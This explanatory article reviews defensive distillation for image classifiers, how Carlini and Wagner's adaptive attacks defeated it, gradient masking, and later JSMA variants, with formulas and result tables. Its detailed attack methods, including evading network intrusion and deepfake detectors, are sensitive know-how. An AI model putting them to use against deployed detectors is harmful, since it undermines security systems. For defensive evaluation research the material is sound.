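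The measurements in the 2015 paper fit this account. Papernot and colleagues sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by the average size of their gradients. Only 8 images had an average below $10^{-40}$ without distillation, compared with 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100. The network also became more confident, although soft labels were meant to discourage overconfidence. At a temperature of 20, its accuracy was 81.39% and its average confidence was 81.06%, with misclassified images counted as zero. Its average confidence on the images it classified correctly was therefore about 99.6%.

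### The 2015 results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two nine-layer networks. Without it, these labelled 99.51% of MNIST test digits and 80.95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. From each dataset the researchers took 100 test images and used JSMA to push each one towards all nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 features. The attack's success rate over these 900 attempts fell sharply as the training temperature rose:

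| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST, only 4 of the 900 attempts succeeded (0.45%). The defence changed accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

The researchers also tried simpler soft labels, which gave the correct class 0.9 and all the others the same small value. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST, and they concluded that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes mattered. The table suggests that temperature mattered too, since distillation at a temperature of 1 barely helped. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) supports this reading, as it reports that a high training temperature alone greatly increased robustness to untargeted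 gradient attacks. Both results come from attacks that rely on gradients, so they can't show whether the temperature moved the class boundaries or only hid the gradients.

Papernot and colleagues calculated the robustness score by averaging the minimum perturbation over all 10,000 test images in each dataset. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of features to 13.79% with distillation at a temperature of 20, an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at a temperature of 50, an increase of 556%. Elsewhere the paper gives the final scores as 14.08% and 2.57%. The best success rates and the robustness scores therefore come from networks trained at different temperatures.

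*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence the same year with stronger attacks, and Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, agreed that it had destroyed the gradients instead of reducing the network's errors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original figures, a fall in attack success to below 0.5% and an increase of about 800% in the average minimum number of changed features.

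### The effect of the 112-pixel cap

JSMA could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, or 14.29%. The distilled network's score of 13.79% is about 108 pixels, just under this cap. Papernot and colleagues do not state how they counted digits on which every attempt failed. They most likely counted each of these digits at the cap, an inference that the published success rates support. If so, the score mostly reflects failed attacks.

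At a temperature of 20, 12 of the 900 attempts (1.34%) succeeded. Even if all 12 were on different digits, the attack found no adversarial sample for at least 88 of the 100 digits. Counting each of those 88 as 14.29%, the maximum, puts the average between 12.6% and 14.29%. The reported 13.79% falls within this narrow range, though the comparison assumes that the 100 digits were typical of the full test set.

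Other explanations are less plausible. If the researchers left out the failures, the few digits with a successful attack needed 108 pixels on average for their easiest target, so nearly all of those attacks succeeded just before the cap. If the researchers removed the cap for this measurement, at least 88% of the digits needed more than 112 pixels. Those digits could have averaged at most about 123 pixels if the overall average was 108, so nearly all of their attacks would have succeeded soon after the cap.

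If failures did count as 112 pixels, the reported improvement depends heavily on that cap. The undefended network's score of 12 pixels mostly reflects how many changes the attack needed, because the attack nearly always succeeded. The distilled network's score could not exceed the cap of 112 pixels, or 14.29%, so the largest increase the experiment could have shown was 822%, and the reported increase was 790%. If the attack had kept failing, doubling the cap would have roughly doubled the distilled network's score without any change to the network.

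The effect on CIFAR-10 is harder to judge. If each colour value counts as a feature, the cap is 3.65% of the image, above the score of 2.56%. At a temperature of 50, about 56 of the 900 attempts succeeded, so at least 44 of the 100 images had no successful attack. Counting these images at the cap would give an average between 1.6% and 3.65%. The reported score falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm that they were counted this way.

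A capped average is also hard to interpret as a bound. When an attack succeeds with 30 changes, the true minimum is at most 30, so if the attack succeeds on every sample, the average is an upper bound on the network's robustness. When an attack fails at 112 changes, the true minimum could be 5 if the attack missed a small set of changes that works, or 300 if no smaller set does. Counting the failure as 112 could therefore make the score too high or too low.

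*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends running an attack with no distance limit and reporting the mean or median distance. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, because the attacker can replace the input with a real image from another class. The guide allows a limit if researchers state it and count anything beyond it as a failure. The median is particularly useful when some attacks fail, because researchers don't have to make up a value for each failure. For the distilled MNIST network, the median would have been more than 112 pixels.

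## Why a failed attack does not show robustness

Even a crude attack gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation when it succeeds. A lower bound of 30 pixels, for example, is much harder to prove, because it means that no change to fewer than 30 pixels works, whichever pixels and values the attacker picks. JSMA follows a single sequence of choices, so when it stops without success after changing 112 pixels, it has ruled out almost none of the possible changes.

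Upper bounds can't rank networks either. If an attack needs 12 changes on one network and 108 on another, the true minima could still be 12 and 10. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the same point about attacks in general. They provide upper bounds, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show there is no way past a defence, because an attacker needs to find only one. Researchers can prove lower bounds for some networks, but not by running attacks like JSMA.

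### Why JSMA failed on distilled networks

JSMA had low success rates on defensively distilled networks, but Carlini and Wagner soon repaired it so that it worked on them, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Later that year, they introduced new, stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They explained in both papers why JSMA had failed.

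Papernot and colleagues used the version of JSMA that works on probabilities. The distilled network's logits were so much larger that the target class's probability and its derivatives rounded to zero, which happens when the target's logit is more than about 100 below the largest logit. A gap of just over 1 on an ordinary network becomes that large when the logits are 100 times larger. No pair of pixels then has a positive target derivative, so the attack cannot choose any pixels to change.

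The version that works on logits avoids this problem but also fails. Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to the equal weight it gives to likely and unlikely classes, and argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits larger. Size alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every derivative by 100, so the same pairs meet the conditions, their scores stay in the same order, and JSMA makes the same choices. The distilled network's logits must also differ from the ordinary network's in some other way. This may be because soft labels train the network to reproduce differences among unlikely classes, which ordinary labels don't include.

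### The repaired attack

To repair JSMA, Carlini and Wagner first went back to probabilities but divided the logits by the distillation temperature:

$$\hat F(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

This keeps the derivatives large enough for the computer to represent. The attacker uses $\hat F$ only to choose pixels, and the network and its labels stay the same.

Second, they replaced the product in the saliency map with a difference. With $a_i$ again the target's derivative and $b_i$ the sum for the other classes, both now calculated from $\hat F$, the new score for a pair of pixels is

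$$(a_p + a_q) - (b_p + b_q) = (a_p - b_p) + (a_q - b_q)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two pixels' individual scores, so the best pair is the two pixels with the highest individual scores, and the attacker doesn't need to search through pairs. The third change is therefore to score single pixels and change one at a time. An MNIST digit then has 784 candidates instead of 306,936, and the attacker can recompute the derivatives after changing each pixel.

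Since $b_i = -a_i$ for probabilities, the score $a_i - b_i$ of a single pixel is $2a_i$, so the repaired attack picks the pixel that most increases the target's softened probability. The original product would have ranked the pairs that meet JSMA's conditions in the same order. Dividing by the temperature was therefore the essential repair. Carlini and Wagner report that the difference worked slightly better than the product, perhaps because it still ranks pixels when none of them meets JSMA's conditions.

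They tested the attack on MNIST with the same nine-layer design and a temperature of 100. It reached the target class on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36.4 of the 784 pixels, or 4.6%. (The paper gives 4.7% because it counts 768 pixels.) Papernot and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.45% at this temperature.

On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that the distilled network is no more secure. They warn against taking the difference as evidence that distillation made the network easier to fool, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks.

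### Removing pixels instead of adding them

The stronger attacks in the second paper also measure the target's progress differently. They use the function

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right)$$

which is the target's deficit against its strongest rival, or zero once it has caught up. It uses logits, so it doesn't vanish when the network is confident, and it ignores classes that are far behind. The L2 attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times this deficit, and searches for a suitable $c$. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, a smaller $c$ compensates.

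The choice of function matters even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner tried seven on an ordinary MNIST network, including the same formula with probabilities in place of logits. With random targets, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded in 44 to 74% of attempts, depending on how the attack kept pixels between 0 and 1. With the hardest target, the probability version succeeded in only 18 to 53%. It did worse because a probability's gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply on the way to the target, which makes it hard to find a single value of $c$ that suits the whole search.

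Their L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool for finding pixels that it can leave alone:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change by its gradient at the finished adversarial sample.
3. Return the least useful pixel to its original value and fix it there.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the last solution. Continue until it fails, and keep the last sample that worked.

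JSMA starts with an empty set of pixels to change and adds to it, usually setting each pixel to full intensity, without reconsidering earlier choices. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel in the set, then removes some and readjusts the values of the rest in each round. It is still greedy, because it never returns a removed pixel to the set. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as minimal but possibly not the smallest, so its size is another upper bound on the number of pixels that must change.

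The average number of changed pixels on MNIST was:

| Attack | Network | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 attack | Undistilled | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 attack | Distilled | 10 | 19 | 36 |
| JSMA on probabilities | Undistilled | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| JSMA on probabilities | Distilled | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The average number of changed features depended far more on the attack than on the defence. Distillation raised the L0 attack's averages by 9 to 19%, while replacing the L0 attack with JSMA on the undistilled network raised them by 100 to 203%. All these averages come from attacks that succeeded on every image, with no limit on the number of changes.

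The easiest-target column is the closest match to the 2015 robustness score. That score was about 108 pixels for the distilled MNIST network, while the L0 attack needed to change 10. The two teams trained their own networks and used different test images, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 11.

Distillation may have had some real effect on CIFAR-10. The L0 averages rose by only 15 to 25%, but the L2 distances roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36 for the easiest target and from 0.33 to 0.60 for a random one. Carlini and Wagner call their L0 and L2 attacks "slightly worse" on distilled networks, which understates the L2 increase. But the new distances are also upper bounds, so part of the increase could come from the attack working less well.

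They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. But the average L2 distance to a random target had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. A higher temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial samples further away.

JSMA did no better on ImageNet, even though the network had no defence. Its search over pairs of pixels was too slow to run, and when Carlini and Wagner dropped the pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply. Their own L0 attack always succeeded, changing on average only about 0.05% of the pixels to reach any wrong class. Someone who had tried only JSMA might have concluded that large images are much harder to attack than small ones.

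Finally, Carlini and Wagner fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They crafted samples on an ordinary network and required the target class's logit to exceed all others by a chosen margin, which made the samples more likely to fool a second network. Nearly all samples transferred between two ordinary networks at a margin of about 20, while the distilled network required a margin of 40.

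### The defenders' replies

Papernot and McDaniel published *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* in July 2016. It does not mention Carlini and Wagner's first paper, which came out the same month. They attacked 10,000 MNIST test digits with the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attack fooled the undefended network 88.03% of the time, but fooled a network distilled at a temperature of 100 less than 1.5% of the time. This added a second failed attack to the evidence for distillation, but the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, which distillation can also flatten.

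The same attack worked when the gradient came from a different network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained an undistilled substitute on the distilled network's outputs, then used the substitute to craft fast gradient sign samples. These samples fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100), although the direct attack did not.

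Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found an even simpler way around the defence. They trained a network to tell two digits apart and distilled it at a temperature of 30. The ordinary sign method, which raises the loss on the correct class, mostly failed. The targeted version, which lowers the loss on the other class, succeeded. With only two classes, both attacks have the same goal and differ only in their gradients, so the network can't be robust to one and vulnerable to the other.

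The loss gradient weights each logit's gradient by $F_j - y_j$, and on a very confident network all these weights are close to 0 for an untargeted attacker. A targeted attacker uses the target as the label, so the weights are about 0 − 1 = −1 for the target and 1 − 0 = 1 for the current class, which gives a strong signal.

This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner, who reported that the targeted sign method failed because its gradients were almost always zero. The order of the arithmetic is a likely explanation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so its gradient is minus the probability's gradient divided by the probability. The ratio of these two tiny numbers isn't tiny, but a program can't compute it after rounding the probability to zero. JSMA uses the probability's gradient without this division, which is enough to explain why it fails despite being a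 targeted attack. It remains unclear why the sign method still failed after division by the temperature, which Carlini and Wagner reported but could not explain.

Katzir and Elovici call defensive distillation "highly effective" against untargeted attacks. It does block those that rely on the network's own loss gradient, but the substitute attack was also untargeted, and it worked. They also conclude that a defence against targeted attacks would have to destroy the network's ability to learn, since training uses the same gradients. This follows only if removing the gradients is the only way to stop an attack, but a network can also resist attack if it has useful gradients that lead to the target class only after a large change.

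In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that the original defence "can now be evaded", either with substitute models or with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. To create the training labels, they ran a first network 20 times on each image with random neurons switched off, and measured how much the logits varied. The more the logits varied, the more of the label's probability they assigned to the outlier class. They then trained a second network on these labels.

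The new network labelled 97.28% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 98.41% without the defence. It corrected or flagged a large share of the sign-method and JSMA samples with an L2 distance below 4, but some settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded. Papernot and McDaniel also crafted samples on substitute networks with and without the defence, and these worked about as well as direct attacks. This is better evidence than the 2015 tests, because if the defence had masked gradients, the samples from substitutes would probably have worked better than direct attacks. They still called their evaluation preliminary.

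### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the name "gradient masking" for this kind of failure. It occurs when a network has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, although adversarial samples still exist nearby.

A direct attack can also miss weaknesses in a network defended by adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial samples with their correct labels. In one experiment, an MNIST network trained on fast gradient sign samples with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ was attacked with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Samples made directly on the network fooled it 43% of the time, while samples made on a substitute fooled it 71% of the time. The substitute attack used less information about the network but succeeded more often, so the direct attack must have missed many samples that worked. When the network was trained with $\varepsilon = 0.3$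 instead, the substitute attack's success rate fell to 10%, below the direct attack's 30%.

Goodfellow shows how easily a network can acquire masked gradients. For example, rounding every pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels before the network sees it barely changes the network's answers or its weaknesses. But the rounding usually removes a sufficiently small change to a pixel, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

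Goodfellow used this example against CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the minimum perturbation by sampling gradients around an image. On the network with rounding, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so the score suggests extreme robustness. He objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they use logits, which avoids saturated probabilities, and sample many points around each image. They also worked on extending the score to networks with steps such as rounding. These are reasonable answers to particular kinds of masking, but a finite sample can still miss a small region where the network's output changes quickly.

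Gradients can become zero without anyone intending it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in ordinary networks trained on voting data. The networks were so confident that their outputs often rounded to exactly 1 and 0, which removed the gradients, as it had with distillation. A modified loss based on the logits made the attack work again.

Attacks that use no gradients can also test a defense. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the network's final label, which the distillation temperature does not affect. In tests with this attack, distillation did not significantly increase robustness.

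### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner's repair of JSMA was an early example, and they advised anyone proposing a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it. The reason may be superficial and easy to fix.

Athalye and colleagues applied this advice to nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, whose developers claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself masks them. They describe three causes and a way around each:

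| Problem | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| A step such as rounding has no useful derivative | Runs the step as normal, but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients |
| The defence alters each input at random | Averages the gradient over many random alterations |
| A long chain of calculations makes gradients vanish or explode | Rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

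These techniques reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0 and 9%, while the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not contradict their developers' claims. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every colour value could change by up to 0.031. All these tests used the L2 or L∞ distance, so they don't show how the defences would fare if an attacker could change a few pixels completely.

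Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients: (1) a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one; (2) a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one; (3) random guessing finds adversarial samples that gradient attacks miss; (4) allowing a larger change doesn't raise the success rate; and (5) an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs. The adversarially trained network with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ showed the second sign. The 2015 tests of defensive distillation could not have revealed the fifth, because JSMA had to stop at 112 changed features.

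Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that the five signs don't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had said when they published the list. If a defence passes all five tests, five more attempts to find a problem have failed, which is useful evidence but doesn't give a lower bound on the defence's robustness.

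Even an adaptive evaluation can miss an attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning for each defence.

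Many researchers nevertheless rely on AutoAttack, a package with fixed settings. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it combines two versions of projected gradient descent with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. This makes it a more reliable test than any one of those attacks alone. But *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that high accuracy under AutoAttack could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and the package can't distinguish the two. AutoAttack also has no test for the L0 distance.

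*Adversarial Frontiers* instead runs a pool of attacks that each look for the smallest perturbation, and keeps the best result for each image. Suppose one attack needs 12 changes on the first image and 30 on the second, while another needs 20 and 9. Their averages are 21 and 14.5, but the best results average 10.5. Combining attacks is always valid because the smaller of two upper bounds is still an upper bound. For L0, combinations of attacks scored between 98.1 and 99.8% on networks that were not used to choose them, where 100% means matching the best result from the whole pool. However, the L0 pool contained only three basic methods, and all three could miss the same sample.

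Some of this work can now be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They also collected 51 implementations of defences from research code and asked AI agents to break them. In the conference version, the best combination of agents broke 37% of these, and 87% of a second set that researchers had rewritten as exercises. These results, from 2025 models, already count against the strongest reading of "cannot be automated".

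Some defences remain accurate under better attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but lost its accuracy when the attacker used substitute gradients or none at all. Another, which produced more realistic images, stayed accurate under all of these attacks. The attack using its true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it, as expected when gradients are not masked. At the largest perturbations, though, substitute gradients sometimes worked better, so this defence may still mask its gradients to some extent.

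According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training has also held up in tests, but it requires a lot of computation for large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over to kinds of perturbation left out of the training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that covers both fixed and randomised defences. Researchers have repeated the original mistake in a neighbouring field, with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the developers of these defences had tested them with fixed attacks and settings, and that simple adaptations recovered substantially more of the data.

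## Later versions of the saliency map

Papernot and colleagues noted in 2015 that attackers could define other saliency maps, and that the choice of map could greatly affect the distortion. Later versions of JSMA keep the Jacobian and the greedy choice of features but change the score. The original score requires a target class, allows features to move in only one direction, gives all the other classes equal weight and doesn't account for how far a feature can still move. The search over pairs of features is also slow on large images.

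### Attacking without a target

Many attackers only want the network to be wrong. To use JSMA for this, they would have to run it once for every wrong class and keep the best result. Wiyatno and Xu avoid the extra runs by reversing the map. Let $y$ be the current class, $a_i$ the derivative of its output with respect to feature $i$, and $b_i$ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. To increase pixels, the attacker looks for the pair that maximises

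$$|a_p + a_q| \times (b_p + b_q) \quad \text{with} \quad a_p + a_q < 0, \quad b_p + b_q > 0$$

The attacker chooses a pair of pixels whose increase lowers the model's output for the current class and raises the combined output for the other classes. To decrease pixel values instead, the attacker reverses both conditions. The attack stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

As in the targeted attack, the two conditions are equivalent when the outputs are probabilities, and the best pair is the two pixels whose changes most reduce the current class's probability. These pixels also have the largest loss gradients, so the attacker needs the same gradient as the fast gradient sign method.

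Wiyatno and Xu tested their attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. They used probabilities and full steps, and set no limit on the number of changes. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The average numbers of changed features were:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
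|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, increasing | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Targeted, decreasing | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| Non-targeted, increasing | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Non-targeted, decreasing | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Maximal | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The targeted rows count only the easiest target for each image, which the attacker can't identify without trying all nine. A single non-targeted run that increases pixels saves eight runs and needs just 4 to 17% more changes.

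### Both directions and every class

The last row of the table is Wiyatno and Xu's maximal version. At each iteration, the attacker scores every pair for every class, including the current one, by

$$-(a_p + a_q)(b_p + b_q)$$

$a$ is the class the attacker is scoring. The score is positive whenever the two sums have opposite signs. The attacker picks the pair of pixels with the highest score and moves both in the direction that raises the class's output, or lowers it if $a$ is the current class. If the steps are smaller than the full range, a pixel could move back and forth, so the attack drops any pixel that reverses direction.

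Wiyatno and Xu conclude that the maximal version did better than the others, but with full steps it needed the fewest changes only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it changed 17.4 features, compared with 15.0 for the targeted attack. It did worse there even though its search includes every move open to the targeted attack at each iteration, so the highest-scoring move is not always the best one. One likely reason is that the attacker can raise one class in one iteration and a different class in the next. With smaller, capped steps on MNIST, the maximal version made an average of 31.5 changes, well below the 41.6 for the targeted attack that increases pixels, although the maximal version succeeded on 98.2% of images rather than all of them.

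Both pixels in a pair still have to move the same way. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, score single features instead and choose a direction for each. A feature qualifies if

$$(a_i > 0 \text{ and } b_i < 0) \quad \text{or} \quad (a_i < 0 \text{ and } b_i > 0)$$

with $a_i$ again the target's derivative. The attacker raises the feature in the first case and lowers it in the second. The original rule would discard half of these features, whichever direction the attacker had chosen in advance.

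Sheatsley and colleagues designed the Adaptive JSMA attack for network intrusion detection, where many combinations of features are impossible. If the attack changes a connection's service to one that exists only under TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero any features that TCP does not allow. These extra changes count towards the L0 distance. On NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network traffic records, the attack made a network classify at least 99% of malicious connections of each type as benign, changing about 4.2 of 123 features on average. The network was a fairly weak detector even before the attack, with an accuracy of about 77%.

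Variants like this one are common outside image recognition. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) classifies 13 of 19 gradient attacks on tabular data as adaptations of methods for images. One of them converts mixed data to a continuous representation, runs JSMA on it and projects the result back onto valid values.

### Weighting the other classes

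Wiyatno and Xu also tested logits and found a much larger gap between targeted and non-targeted attacks. On an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 1, the targeted attack that increases pixel values needed an average of 52.0 changes even for the easiest target, and the non-targeted one needed 20.0. At a temperature of 100, the averages were 37.1 and 16.2. Both attacks succeeded on every image, although Carlini and Wagner had reported that JSMA fails on distilled networks even when it uses logits.

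The equal weights in $b_i$ may explain the gap. In a targeted attack on ten classes, the current class is one of nine in the sum, so lowering its output counts no more toward the score than lowering that of a class that was already unlikely. In a non-targeted attack, one factor of the score depends only on the current class.

Combey and colleagues give an example in which the current class has a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01 and all the others zero. Only the current class is worth lowering here. Their Weighted JSMA therefore multiplies each class's derivative by its probability:

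$$b_i^W = \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The rest of the score is unchanged. If $a_i$ is the derivative of the target's logit, the score is $a_i\,|b_i^W|$ when $a_i$ is positive and $b_i^W$ is negative, and zero otherwise. For pairs, the attacker adds the two features' values as before.

Combey and colleagues derive the weights from the logarithm of the target's probability:

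$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\,a_i - b_i^W$$

If a feature meets both conditions, both terms on the right raise the target's probability. The original conditions do not guarantee this. But the new conditions are stricter than necessary. The attack rejects a feature with a large positive $a_i$ and a slightly positive $b_i^W$, even though that feature also raises the target's probability.

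The derivation also gives a difference, while Weighted JSMA uses a product. An attacker who ranked pairs by the difference would make the same choices as JSMA on probabilities, since taking the logarithm doesn't change the order. Switching the original attack from logits to probabilities may therefore give part of the benefit of the weights. Combey and colleagues did not include that version in their targeted tests.

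Attackers can add other weights in the same way. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attacks deepfake detectors with the original pair score, calculated from the averaged logits of several networks. It multiplies this score by a mask that gives more weight to areas a vision-language model flagged as odd.

### Room left to move

Taylor JSMA, also from Combey and colleagues, adds the feature's current value to the weighted score. With values between 0 and 1, a feature can still rise by $1 - x_i$, and the attacker multiplies both factors by this amount:

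$$\alpha_i = (1 - x_i)\,a_i, \qquad \beta_i = (1 - x_i)\,b_i^W$$

The score is $\alpha_i\,|\beta_i|$ under the same sign conditions. The name comes from the Taylor approximation. An attacker with an L0 budget uses the same linear estimate to rank each feature by its gradient times how far the feature can still change.

Taylor JSMA multiplies by the room a feature has left to increase, $1 - x_i$, twice, so the score for a single feature is the weighted score times $(1 - x_i)^2$. A pixel at 0.5 needs four times the weighted score of a black pixel to rank equally. By the linear estimate, its gradient would only have to be twice as large. Combey and colleagues motivate the score with a single factor of $1 - x_i$ and do not discuss the squaring.

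A small invented example shows how the three scores can disagree. A network gives the current class a probability of 0.8, and the target and a third class 0.1 each. The attacker may raise one of three features, all of which raise the target's logit at a rate of 2:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Derivative, target | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Derivative, current class | 1 | −3 | −2 |
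| Derivative, third class | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| Original score | **10** | 6 | 2 |
| Weighted score | 0 | **4.8** | 3 |
| Taylor score | 0 | 0.19 | **3** |

For feature A, the plain sum over the other classes is 1 − 6 = −5, which gives the highest original score, 2 × 5 = 10. Most of this score comes from the third class, which has a weight of only 0.1. The weighted sum is positive, 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.2, which rules the feature out. Feature B lowers the current class fastest and has the highest weighted score, 2 × 2.4 = 4.8. But it can rise by only 0.2, which reduces its Taylor score to 4.8 × 0.2² ≈ 0.19. Feature C has its full range left, so its Taylor score stays at 3.

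The current class starts with a logit lead of about 2.1 over the target. If the derivatives stay constant as a feature changes, raising A or B to 1 reduces the lead by 1, so the label stays the same. Raising C reduces it by 4, and the network outputs the target class. The Taylor score therefore selects C, the only single change that works. The weighted score is still too strict in rejecting A, since raising A would increase the target's probability from 0.10 to about 0.25.

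### Measured gains

Combey and colleagues compared the three scores on a LeNet-5 network for MNIST and a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They attacked every correctly classified test image with all nine wrong classes as targets, and allowed 112 changed features on both datasets. The averages cover only successful attempts:

| Dataset | Score | Success rate | Changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
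| MNIST | Original | 87.34% | 44.63 |
| MNIST | Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 |
| MNIST | Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Taylor | 96.96% | 37.45 |

These averages understate the improvement because they leave out failures, and the original attack failed more often. If each failure counts as 112 changes, the MNIST averages are about 53 for the original score and 37 for the Taylor score, a difference of 17 features instead of 9.

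The weights account for most of the gain, and the room each pixel has left to change accounts for a smaller part. The room helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because most MNIST pixels are black and have their full range left. One possible explanation is that the pixels an attacker wants to change on a digit often lie at the grey edges of the strokes.

On a second, slightly less accurate LeNet-5, the original attack succeeded in 96.7% of attempts and the new versions in more than 99.5%. The original attack's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than on the first LeNet-5, a difference nearly as large as the one between the original and new attacks on that first network.

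The new scores need only a few extra multiplications, so taking fewer iterations makes the attack faster. On 1,000 MNIST images, crafting one sample at a time, the original attack took 3,964 seconds, the weighted version 3,092 and the Taylor version 2,797. When Combey and colleagues ran all the images together as a batch, each version took about 250 seconds, because a batch continues until its slowest image is finished.

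Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack still needed fewer changes. On the first 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 24.97 features on average, a third fewer than Taylor JSMA changed on the full test set. But it took about an hour and a half to craft nine samples from one image, 54 times as long as the weighted and Taylor attacks, which took about 100 seconds.

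The gap in changed features was narrower for non-targeted attacks on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Combey and colleagues applied the new scores to Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted and maximal versions, and attacked the first 1,000 test images:

| Attack | Success rate | Changed features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, original score | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
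| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal, original score | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

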